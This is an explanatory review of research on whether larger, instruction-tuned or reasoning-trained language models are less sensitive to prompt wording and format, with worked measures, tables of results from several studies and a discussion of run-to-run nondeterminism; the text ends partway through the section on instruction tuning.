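# Do scale and reasoning training make language models less sensitive to prompts and more consistent?

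## What are prompt sensitivity and inconsistency, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers, or in its test score, when the prompt changes but the task does not. For example, a model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone rewords it, puts the answer options in brackets, or mistypes a word. Models can also give different answers when the same prompt is repeated, and "inconsistency" covers both this and prompt sensitivity. In a 2023 study of prompt formatting, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the layout could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

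A common response to such findings has been to expect that larger models, trained on more text with more computation, would respond to the task regardless of its wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), whose *Brittlebench* study covers typos, spacing and rewording, consider this assumption weakly tested because earlier work looked mostly at small models, or at a few large ones under a narrow set of prompt changes.

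Whether the expectation holds matters to users, because they type one wording and see one answer, without knowing what a slightly different wording would have produced. It also matters to anyone who reads benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models, and a model's score usually comes from a single phrasing of each question. When Romanou and colleagues altered the prompts given to six openly available models, a single kind of change reordered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

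### From prompt to answer

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, then the model repeats the process on the longer text. The software usually picks by sampling, a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

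Any edit to the prompt shifts all the later probabilities a little. Whether the answer changes depends on how close the probabilities of the most likely words were. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where they were close. At one point in a reply, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the model then continued from different text.

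Near-ties between answers also suggest a plausible reason to expect larger models to be less sensitive to prompts. If better training makes the correct answer much more probable than the alternatives, a small change to the prompt will not change the model's answer. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of this kind in models of that year. The more probability a model gave to the correct answer, the less its correctness depended on the prompt.

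Both runs that Yuan and colleagues compared used temperature zero, so neither involved random sampling. The difference came from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the sum of rounded numbers depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, explains why the order varies in a service with many users. The server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, and the fast arithmetic routines add in a different order for different batch sizes. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users can't control which other requests are in their batch.

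To see how much this matters, Thinking Machines had a large Qwen3 model complete "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the texts gave his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the software added numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of the fixed-order software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

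This kind of divergence does not always happen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a smaller Qwen3 model in five batch settings, and only the batch of eight produced text that differed from the output when the prompt was run alone. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), differences in the last digits matter when the two highest scores are nearly equal.

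Much of this variation leaves the substance of a reply unchanged, but some of it affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran a small model with greedy decoding on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve was about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format.

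### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The probabilities come from training, which developers now do in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model learns language and a great deal of knowledge this way, but it treats a prompt as the opening of a document, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests and good responses, so that it does what the prompt asks. To make a reasoning model, developers add another round of training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In principle, this could make it more consistent, because it can restate a clumsy question in its own terms,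 or less consistent, because every extra token is another place where two runs can diverge.

### Telling a prompt effect from a re-run

A single pair of answers cannot show whether a difference came from rewording the prompt or from variation between runs. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 90% of the time, whatever the wording. If it is asked twice, the probability that one answer is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, whether or not the question is reworded in between. An experiment therefore shows a prompt effect only when answers differ more across wordings than across repeated runs of one wording, so running each wording only once is not enough. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but for the reasons above it does not eliminate run-to-run variation.

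Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the effect of the prompt from the variation between repeated runs. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each prompt on each model. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%. These percentages will not carry over to questions with one right answer, because the task invites variety and some of the prompts asked for different things (one told the model to adopt a creative persona). But they show that prompts can have a large effect on one outcome and a small effect on another in the same experiment. With only one run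 per prompt, the study could not have distinguished the prompt's effect from variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered prompt once, so they describe their estimate of prompt-induced variation as an upper bound.

The same reasoning applies to studies of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is well within chance. Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like sensitivity to gender. Similarly, the 14.1% is an effect of wording only to the extent that it exceeds the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is run again. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues also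 sample the unchanged prompt repeatedly as a further check.

Benchmark scores also vary by chance with the selection of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that score 50 and 52 on the same 100 true-or-false questions. A different 100 questions of the same kind would typically move either score by about five, so the gap of two is weak evidence that one model is better, even if each model always answered a given question the same way. Comparing results question by question removes much of this noise. In such paired comparisons, Wang found that the noise from models changing their answers between runs was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over several runs is well worth doing.

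These measurements assume that the altered prompt keeps its original meaning. Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving when it neither alters the correct answer nor removes information needed to reach it, a test that typos and stray spaces can pass. In their checks, which used a model judge and human annotators, 99.8% of the sampled cases kept all the crucial information. Paraphrases need more care. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write paraphrases, discarded those too close to the original, and kept the rest only if they passed two automatic checks for unchanged meaning. Human annotators agreed that the meaning was unchanged for 92 to 98% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. The remaining 2 to 8% is small, but not negligible compared with the smaller effects reported in this literature.

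### Spread, flip rate and the worst prompt

In most experiments, researchers put every benchmark question into several prompt templates and compute the model's accuracy with each one. A template is a fixed wording and layout with a slot for the question. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. The standard deviation depends less on these extremes because it uses the accuracies from all the templates. Worst-prompt accuracy is the lowest accuracy, which a cautious reader can use to estimate how the model would perform with an unlucky choice of template.

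Spread can overstate prompt sensitivity, because it grows with the number of templates even when the wording has no effect. If a model has a 0.8 probability of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any run, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. Across ten templates with one run each, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 12 points. Chance produces a smaller gap on real benchmarks, where a model gets many questions right nearly always or nearly never, but a spread from single runs always includes some chance variation.

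The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's answer changes between right and wrong when the prompt changes. Because it counts changes on individual questions, it can disagree with measures based on total scores.

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |
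| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In this table, the model's total score is the same under every prompt, so the spread and standard deviation are zero and the worst-prompt accuracy equals the mean. But switching from prompt A to prompt B makes its answer to question 3 wrong and its answer to question 4 right, a flip rate of 40%. The other two pairs of prompts also give 40%. Zhuo and colleagues average such disagreements over all pairs of prompts to get their sensitivity score, which would be 0.4 for this table. They regard a model as highly robust if it scores below 0.1.

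Faghih and colleagues also measure the share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording, here 20%, and the share it answers correctly under at least one, here 80%. The ordinary score lies between the two. "Worst case" can mean this 20%, which takes the worst wording for each question, or the much higher 60% from the worst single prompt, so the term needs a definition wherever it is used.

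The cancelling shown in the table also happens in practice. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original question with its most frequent result across all the wordings. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 79.2% either way, but the two disagreed on 9.7% of the problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect for GPT-5-mini, released in 2025. Adding irrelevant statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of its answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

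Studies count flips differently, and the choice can matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues count any change of answer as a flip, including a move from one wrong option to another. Faghih and colleagues grade replies to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, got about 1% of one such set right, yet its grade varied across wordings on 47% of the questions. Most of those changes must have been between answering wrongly and declining to answer, which is a kind of inconsistency but is weak evidence of whether the model loses knowledge when the wording changes.

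The plain flip rate also isn't adjusted for a model's accuracy, and the answers of a model that is almost always right can rarely flip. Two other measures relate flips to accuracy. One is chance-corrected agreement (kappa), and the other is the brittleness share, which is the fraction of the variance in right and wrong answers that arises within questions rather than between them.

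## Do larger models depend less on the wording and format of a prompt?

Larger models are usually somewhat less sensitive to changes in the prompt than smaller models from the same family, though some families show almost no effect and in a few cases the larger model is more sensitive. A family is a group of models from one developer, usually released in several sizes and named by their number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2-7B, for example, has about 7 billion parameters and Llama-2-70B has about 70 billion. Comparisons within a family give the best evidence on size because its members share a design and most of their training. Models from different developers differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute a difference between them to size.

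### Early comparisons of accuracy

The 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 came from Llama-2-13B, and they found that larger models were still sensitive to layout. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied rewording instead. Llama-2-70B-chat, the largest model in its family, had a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst wordings. This gap is wider than a spread between templates because it takes the best and worst wording of each request separately, but wording clearly still mattered at 70 billion parameters.

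These results show that large models of the time were sensitive to prompts, but not whether smaller models from the same families were more sensitive. Zhuo and colleagues tested that more directly in 2024, with eight open models on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science, competition mathematics and programming. For each benchmark they wrote 12 prompts by hand, three in each of four styles. The first style gave only the question, the second assigned the model a role, the third added an emotional appeal, and the fourth specified the output format. They scored each model's sensitivity on a benchmark as its flip rate over all pairs of prompts, then averaged the scores over the four benchmarks.

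Of the models tested, Llama-3-70B was the least sensitive to prompts, but InternLM2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are about a tenth of its size, were close behind. Within the Qwen1.5 family, sensitivity stayed nearly flat from 7B to 72B. The abstract's claim that larger models are more robust fits the two Llama models much better than it fits Qwen.

On the programming benchmark, scale helped within the Llama family, where the sensitivity score fell from 0.10 for Llama-3-8B to 0.07 for Llama-3-70B. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.15, worse than Llama-3-8B, which has a ninth of its parameters. GPT-4o also scored 0.15, although its average accuracy was 80%, compared with 71% for Llama-3-70B. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B tended to fail the hard problems under every prompt, whereas GPT-4o often solved them under some prompts and failed under others. So a more capable model can get a worse sensitivity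 score because it sometimes solves problems that a weaker model always fails.

The average over four benchmarks also hides how much a model's sensitivity can vary between them. Qwen1.5-14B was robust on the general knowledge questions but was the most sensitive of the eight models on mathematics.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested open-ended requests, using a language model to mark each reply from 0 to 1 against a reference reply. Each request had three versions, the original and two rewordings. On a benchmark of fairly simple requests, the average difference in marks between versions rose slightly with size, from 0.013 to 0.016 for Llama-3 (8B and 70B) and from 0.022 to 0.036 for Qwen1.5 (14B and 72B). On a harder benchmark, it was about 0.25 for all four models. Rewording a hard request changed the mark by nearly as much as switching between the 8B and 70B Llama models, whose marks differed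 by 0.275 on average. Inconsistency in the judge may account for some of both of these differences, but there is little sign on either benchmark that size made replies steadier.

Size mattered more when the prompt included sample questions with their answers. Without these examples, four Qwen1.5 models from 7B to 110B were about equally sensitive on the general knowledge questions. As Zhuo and colleagues added one, three, five and then seven examples, all four models became less sensitive, and the larger ones improved more. The examples may make clear what kind of answer is expected, and larger models may make better use of them. That could partly explain why sensitivity stayed about the same across Qwen1.5 sizes in the main comparison, where three of the four benchmarks used no examples.

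### Changes in the probability of a reply

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. It misses the case where a model gives the same answer under two prompts but with very different probabilities, and the case where it moves from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed a measure that registers both. Suppose the prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ all ask for the same thing and the model's replies are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The measure takes each reply and compares its probability under its own prompt with its probability under every other prompt:

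ψ = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) · | log( P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ) ) |

Here P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability of reply *y*ⱼ given prompt *x*ᵢ, and *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in *y*ⱼ. Dividing by *L*ⱼ keeps long replies from counting more than short ones. The POSIX score is the average of ψ over all questions. It is zero if rewording the prompt never changes the probability of a reply, and it has no upper limit.

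Suppose a model answers "B" to two prompts, with probability 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other. Its accuracy is the same for both, but both terms of the sum equal log 2, so ψ is about 0.69. A score of 1.12 means that changing the prompt typically makes each token of the reply about three times more or less probable, since *e* to the power 1.12 is about 3.1.

For each question, Chatterjee and colleagues made 20 versions with typos, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. These are the scores of base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

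| Base model | Typos | Templates | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.06 | 1.16 | 0.09 |

In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, the 7B model was roughly twice as sensitive as the 1B model to every kind of edit. The difference was smaller on open-ended requests, where a mixture of all three edits gave POSIX scores of 0.36 for the 1B model and 0.45 for the 7B. It disappeared on a set of hard reasoning tasks where only the template changed (1.02 and 1.03). POSIX ignores whether answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a good score. The 1B model's lower scores therefore don't show that it understood the questions better.

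Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. Their Llama-2 figures support this, but going from 7B to 13B seems to have helped with wording more than with layout. In both the base and chat versions, the 13B model was less sensitive than the 7B to typos and paraphrases, on MMLU and on open-ended requests. The 13B models did worse mainly when the template of a multiple-choice question changed, where the sensitivity score rose from 1.12 to 1.16 for the base model and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the chat model. On the reasoning tasks, template sensitivity rose in the base model and barely changed in the chat model.

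None of these differences is large compared with the effect of a worked example. Adding one example to the MMLU prompts cut Llama-2 7B's template score from 1.12 to 0.51.

### Splitting an answer into the effects of word combinations

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, report the widest comparison of model sizes, with 50 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the clearest evidence that larger models are less sensitive to prompts. They measure how the words of a question combine to produce the answer, and whether the words still combine in the same way after a trivial change to the template.

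Qin and colleagues take the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct option letter and convert it to log-odds, *v* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is one half and grows as *p* rises. They then recompute *v* after replacing some of the words in the question and options with a placeholder token, leaving the template visible. They do this for every possible combination of words, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model for *n* words.

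From these results they compute what each combination of words adds that its parts do not. For two words *a* and *b*, the effect is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = *v*(both visible) − *v*(only *a*) − *v*(only *b*) + *v*(neither).

The paper's illustration is the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. Suppose the log-odds of an answer about beginners are 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" and 2.0 with both. The effect of the pair is then 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7, nearly all of the total. For a larger set of words *S*, the formula adds and subtracts the results for every subset *S*′ in the same manner:

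*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S*′|) · *v*(*S*′), summed over all *S*′ contained in *S*.

When some words of a question are hidden, the model's log-odds for that question exactly equal the value with every word hidden plus the effects of all the word combinations still visible. (The full method also includes effects that appear when any one of several words is visible.) This equality follows from algebra and would hold for any function of *n* on-off switches, so it doesn't prove that a language model works by combining words this way. Better evidence is that the largest 3 to 5% of the effects were enough to reproduce the models' outputs closely.

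The last step is to repeat all this with a second template and compare. The five templates differ in very little: "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, "A." or "A)". Qin and colleagues rescale the effects under each template so that their sizes run from 0 to 1, and keep every combination whose effect exceeds 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. If a combination has effect *I* under one template and *I*′ under the other, its change is

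| *I* − *I*′ | ÷ ( ( |*I*| + |*I*′| ) / 2 ).

The model's score is the average change over combinations, pairs of templates and questions.

One of the paper's examples is a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the effect of "lay" and "eggs" together went from 0.62 to 0.61, a change of about 0.03 by this formula. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together went from 0.52 to −0.06, a change of 2, which is the maximum. Any effect that switches sign gets a 2, even if both values are close to zero, because the distance between a positive and a negative number equals the sum of their absolute values.

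The 50 models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B), which is high for such trivial edits. If every effect kept its sign and changed by the same factor, that factor would be about 4.5 for a score of 1.27 and 15 for a score of 1.75. In the examples Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60 to 80% of the strong effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

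The scores fall with size in most families. The table shows results on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Family | 0.5–1B | 7–8B | 13–14B | 32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, tuned | 1.67 | 1.37 | – | – | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5, tuned | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3, tuned | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.41 | – |
| Llama-2, base | – | 1.72 | 1.63 | – | 1.51 |
| Llama-2, tuned | – | 1.69 | 1.54 | – | 1.43 |
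| OLMo-2, tuned | 1.74 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.62 | – |
| OLMo, base | 1.63 | 1.70 | – | – | – |

Across Qwen2.5's seven sizes, each model is steadier than the next smaller one. OLMo-2 improves from 1B to 7B but not beyond, although its largest model is more than four times the size of the 7B. In the original OLMo family, the 7B model is less steady than the 1B, as in POSIX. Qin and colleagues leave that pair out of their size comparison but report its scores in their full results. They also ran the method on open-ended requests, mainly with Llama-2 models, and in one version they replaced the template edits with paraphrases and reordered instructions. Sensitivity fell with size there too.

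#### Mixture-of-experts models

Counting parameters is less straightforward for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks ("experts"). Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

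Mixture-of-experts models were generally more sensitive than dense ones. The tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1.58, against 1.48 for the dense Qwen3-4B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token, and 1.41 for Qwen3-32B, which has a similar number in total. The mixture-of-experts model was also more sensitive in three other pairs matched by parameters used per token, though one pair compares a Qwen1.5 model with a Qwen2.5 model, so those two also differ in generation. The exception is Mixtral-8x7B, whose base version scored 1.70 against 1.75 for the dense Mistral-7B, while the tuned versions tied. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, nearly twice as many as Mistral-7B, and Qin and colleagues attribute its better result to this. They suggest that the other mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because a small change in the template may send the same question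 to different experts. That is plausible, but they did not record which experts processed each prompt.

#### Combinations of many words

Qin and colleagues also sorted the combinations by length. Short combinations contain up to a third of the words in the question and options, and long ones contain more than two thirds. Long combinations were the least stable in every model shown. Scale improved stability mostly for short combinations, which were already the most stable, and made little difference for long ones. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that models learn stable simple patterns fairly easily but have difficulty learning stable complex ones.

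Some of this contrast may come from the measure. Calculating the effect of a two-word combination involves adding and subtracting four of the model's outputs, while a ten-word combination involves 1,024. If a new template shifted each output a little, independently of the others, the total shift would be about 16 times larger for the ten-word effect (√1,024 ÷ √4). The long combinations could therefore look unstable even if the model's individual outputs barely changed. Nearly all of those outputs also come from questions with words missing, which no user would send. The scores are better evidence of how models rank against each other than of how often a trivial edit would change an answer. The ranking has some support, since models with lower scores also gave the same answer more consistently across templates.

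### Multiple-choice questions about images

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested models on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about pictures. They varied the option labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after or around the label, and the separator between options, giving 48 formats. They also rotated the options through every position, so that a preference for, say, the first option could not explain the results. The ranking of seven small models changed frequently from one format to another. On one benchmark, changing the format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points.

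Rosenthal and colleagues tested whether larger models avoid this by comparing two model sizes in each of three families on one benchmark, V\*Bench, which has questions about small details in high-resolution images.

| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest format | Highest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 72.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5% | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.4% | 32.3% | 36.3% |
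| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 59.7% | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 70.1% | 67.6% | 71.8% |

The larger Qwen model varied much less than the 7B model. Rosenthal and colleagues give deviations of 2.6 and 7.1 points, respectively, although the lowest and highest accuracies they list for the 7B model are 9.1 points apart. The larger Gemma model varied more than the smaller one, by 5.9 points against 3.9. The two GPT-5.2 models, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, both varied by 4.2 points. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does not guarantee stable results.

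The Gemma result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because the smaller model scored close to chance. V\*Bench has 192 questions, which become 596 prompts when the options rotate through every position. A model that always picks the first option is right exactly once per question, so guessing would score about 32% if accuracy is the average over all the prompts. Gemma-3-4B scored between 32.3% and 36.3%. A model that guesses has much the same accuracy under every format, so a change of format had little room to lower its score. The 27B model was accurate enough for the format to make a difference. This does not explain the GPT-5.2 result, since both of its models scored far above chance and the more accurate one was no steadier.

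Much of the sensitivity in this study comes from how the tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which scale does not directly address. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the prompt never contains the plain token "A" that the model is supposed to give as its answer. In formats where this happened, LLaVA-1.5 was 43 points less accurate on average and Qwen2-VL 18 points, while Qwen2.5-VL was unaffected. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the label separate in all 48 formats, and its accuracy varied the least of the seven small models. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so a larger model gets the same awkward tokens as a smaller one, though it may handle them better.

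### Why the studies disagree

Two of these studies tested Llama-2 at 7B and 13B, with conflicting results. When only the template changed, POSIX rose slightly with size on multiple-choice questions, while Qin and colleagues' measure fell from 1.72 to 1.63 for the base models. Both studies made small layout changes, so their different measures are a likely source of the conflict.

Suppose a new template raises the log-odds of the correct letter by 1, whichever words are visible. The interaction score does not change. In the "green hand" example, the effect of the pair becomes 3.0 − 1.2 − 1.1 + 1.0, which is still 1.7, and any uniform shift towards or away from an answer cancels in the same way in every combination. Chatterjee and colleagues' measure includes the full shift, because it changes the probability of the reply. They also score five tokens of each reply when the answer is a single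 letter, and the remaining tokens may depend on the layout too. The 13B model may therefore have combined the words of a question more steadily than the 7B, while the layout still had just as much influence on the probability of a given reply. Neither study tested this.

Measures based on accuracy detect a change only when it is large enough to flip an answer. Rosenthal and colleagues report the spread, in which flips can cancel out, while Zhuo and colleagues count every flip. A larger model could therefore be steadier than a smaller one by one measure and less steady by the other, even if both studies are correct.

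The studies also edited prompts in different ways. Qin and colleagues mostly changed capital letters and punctuation. Zhuo and colleagues added roles, emotional appeals and instructions about the output, any of which might reasonably affect how a model answers. The Llama-2 scores on POSIX suggest that size can reduce sensitivity to paraphrases and typos without reducing sensitivity to layout, so results for one kind of edit may not hold for another.

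Most of the comparisons also involve very few sizes. Chatterjee and colleagues tested two sizes in each of two families, and the two Llama models differed in size by less than a factor of two. Rosenthal and colleagues tested two sizes per family on one small benchmark, where the 2-point difference between the ranges of the two Gemma models amounts to about 12 of 596 prompts. Such comparisons can easily miss a trend, as the results of Qin and colleagues show. Qwen2.5 improved by 0.42 between 0.5B and 72B, but by less than 0.01 between 0.5B and 1.5B and by only 0.02 between 14B and 32B. Across the seven rows of their scores shown above, counting every size they tested, scores improved in 19 of the 22 steps from one size to the next and worsened in the other three.

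Testing too few sizes cannot explain the flat result for Qwen1.5, because the largest model tested had ten times the parameters of the smallest. Later Qwen generations did show a steady fall in sensitivity, but those tests used a different measure and much lighter edits, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the models or only from the test.

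## Does instruction tuning make models steadier?

Instruction tuning usually makes a model less sensitive to the layout of a prompt. The evidence is mixed on whether it also makes models less sensitive to rewording. Tuned models do best with instructions like those in their training data.

There is good reason to expect tuning to help, because developers often build the training data from collections that give several instructions for each task. A film review might appear once under "Is this review positive or negative?" and again under "Pick the sentiment of the following text", with the same correct answer. A model that relies on some detail of the first wording will do badly on the second, so training pushes it to rely on what the wordings have in common, which is the task. Qin and colleagues also suggest that a tuned model, having seen many requests paired with responses, can better tell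 what the template is for and focus on the question.

But training only rewards good answers to the prompts in the training data. A model can do well by learning how to respond to each of those prompts, without learning to respond the same way to others that mean the same thing. It would then be steady only across the phrasings it was trained on.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

In Qin and colleagues' comparison, almost all the tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions on ARC, and the MMLU results showed the same trend. As with increases in model size, the improvement was mostly on short combinations of words, while long combinations stayed unstable.

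Chatterjee and colleagues concluded in 2024 that instruction tuning does not necessarily reduce sensitivity to prompts. Their POSIX score measures how much the probability of a reply changes between prompts. The table gives the scores for four base models and their tuned versions.

| Model | Exam questions, templates | Exam questions, paraphrases | Open-ended, templates | Open-ended, paraphrases |
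|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Qin and colleagues' main test changed only the template, and most POSIX scores also fell when the template changed. The one clear exception was Mistral on exam questions. POSIX scores rose mainly when prompts were reworded. On open-ended requests, all four tuned models were more sensitive to both paraphrases and typos than their base versions.

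The kind of edit can't be the whole explanation, because Qin and colleagues also paraphrased open-ended requests and still found the tuned models steadier. The choice of models may matter. Half the models Qin and colleagues tested came from the Qwen family, which Chatterjee and colleagues did not test, and some of the largest increases in POSIX came from OLMo.

Another possible reason is that the two measures treat a model's confidence differently. Qin and colleagues rescale each model's effects to run from 0 to 1, so tripling every effect would leave the score unchanged. POSIX averages the log of the ratio between a reply's probabilities under different prompts, without rescaling. Suppose a base model's log-odds for some reply are 1 under one prompt and −1 under another. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the log ratio is 1.0. If tuning triples both log-odds, the probabilities become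 0.95 and 0.05 and the log ratio rises to 3.0, although the model switches replies in both cases. When the model keeps its reply, extra confidence lowers the log ratio instead. For example, tripling log-odds of 2 and 1 reduces it from 0.19 to 0.05.

Paraphrasing an open-ended request will usually change the exact words of the reply, so a more confident model could get a worse POSIX score even if its replies kept their meaning. Changing the template is more likely to leave the reply unchanged, in which case confidence would improve the score. This explanation fits the open-ended columns of the table fairly well, but neither study separated confidence from sensitivity.

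Tuned models have often had further training, such as training on human preferences between replies. To isolate instruction tuning, Chatterjee and colleagues took the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B and tuned them only on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The template score on exam questions fell from 1.12 to 0.23 for Llama-2 and from 1.22 to 0.67 for Mistral, far below the scores of the developers' own tuned versions. Sensitivity to typos and paraphrases did not improve on the same questions, and for Mistral it rose from 0.07 to 0.14 for typos and from 0.11 to 0.19 for paraphrases. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that FLAN helped with templates because it contains many multiple-choice questions in a variety of templates, which would mean that the models became steadier only against the kind of variation they were trained on.

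A worked example in the prompt can give a base model much of the steadiness that tuning provides. With one example, base Mistral's template sensitivity score on exam questions fell from 1.22 to 0.20, while the tuned version's fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Tuned Llama-2 was still less sensitive to template changes than its base model with the example, but both base models were less sensitive than their tuned versions to typos and paraphrases.

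### Instructions outside the training data

A more direct test is to give tuned models instructions that were not in their training data. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) recruited 36 graduate students in language processing, who wrote 319 instructions that they would use themselves. The researchers compared these with instructions from each model's own tuning data, on MMLU and on 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of short tests. The models were small by today's standards, with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

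| Model | Accuracy, familiar instructions | Accuracy, new instructions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

The average drop in this table is 3.8 points. The paper's text gives larger drops, over five points on average and 6.9 for the largest Flan-T5, but its own table doesn't support those figures.

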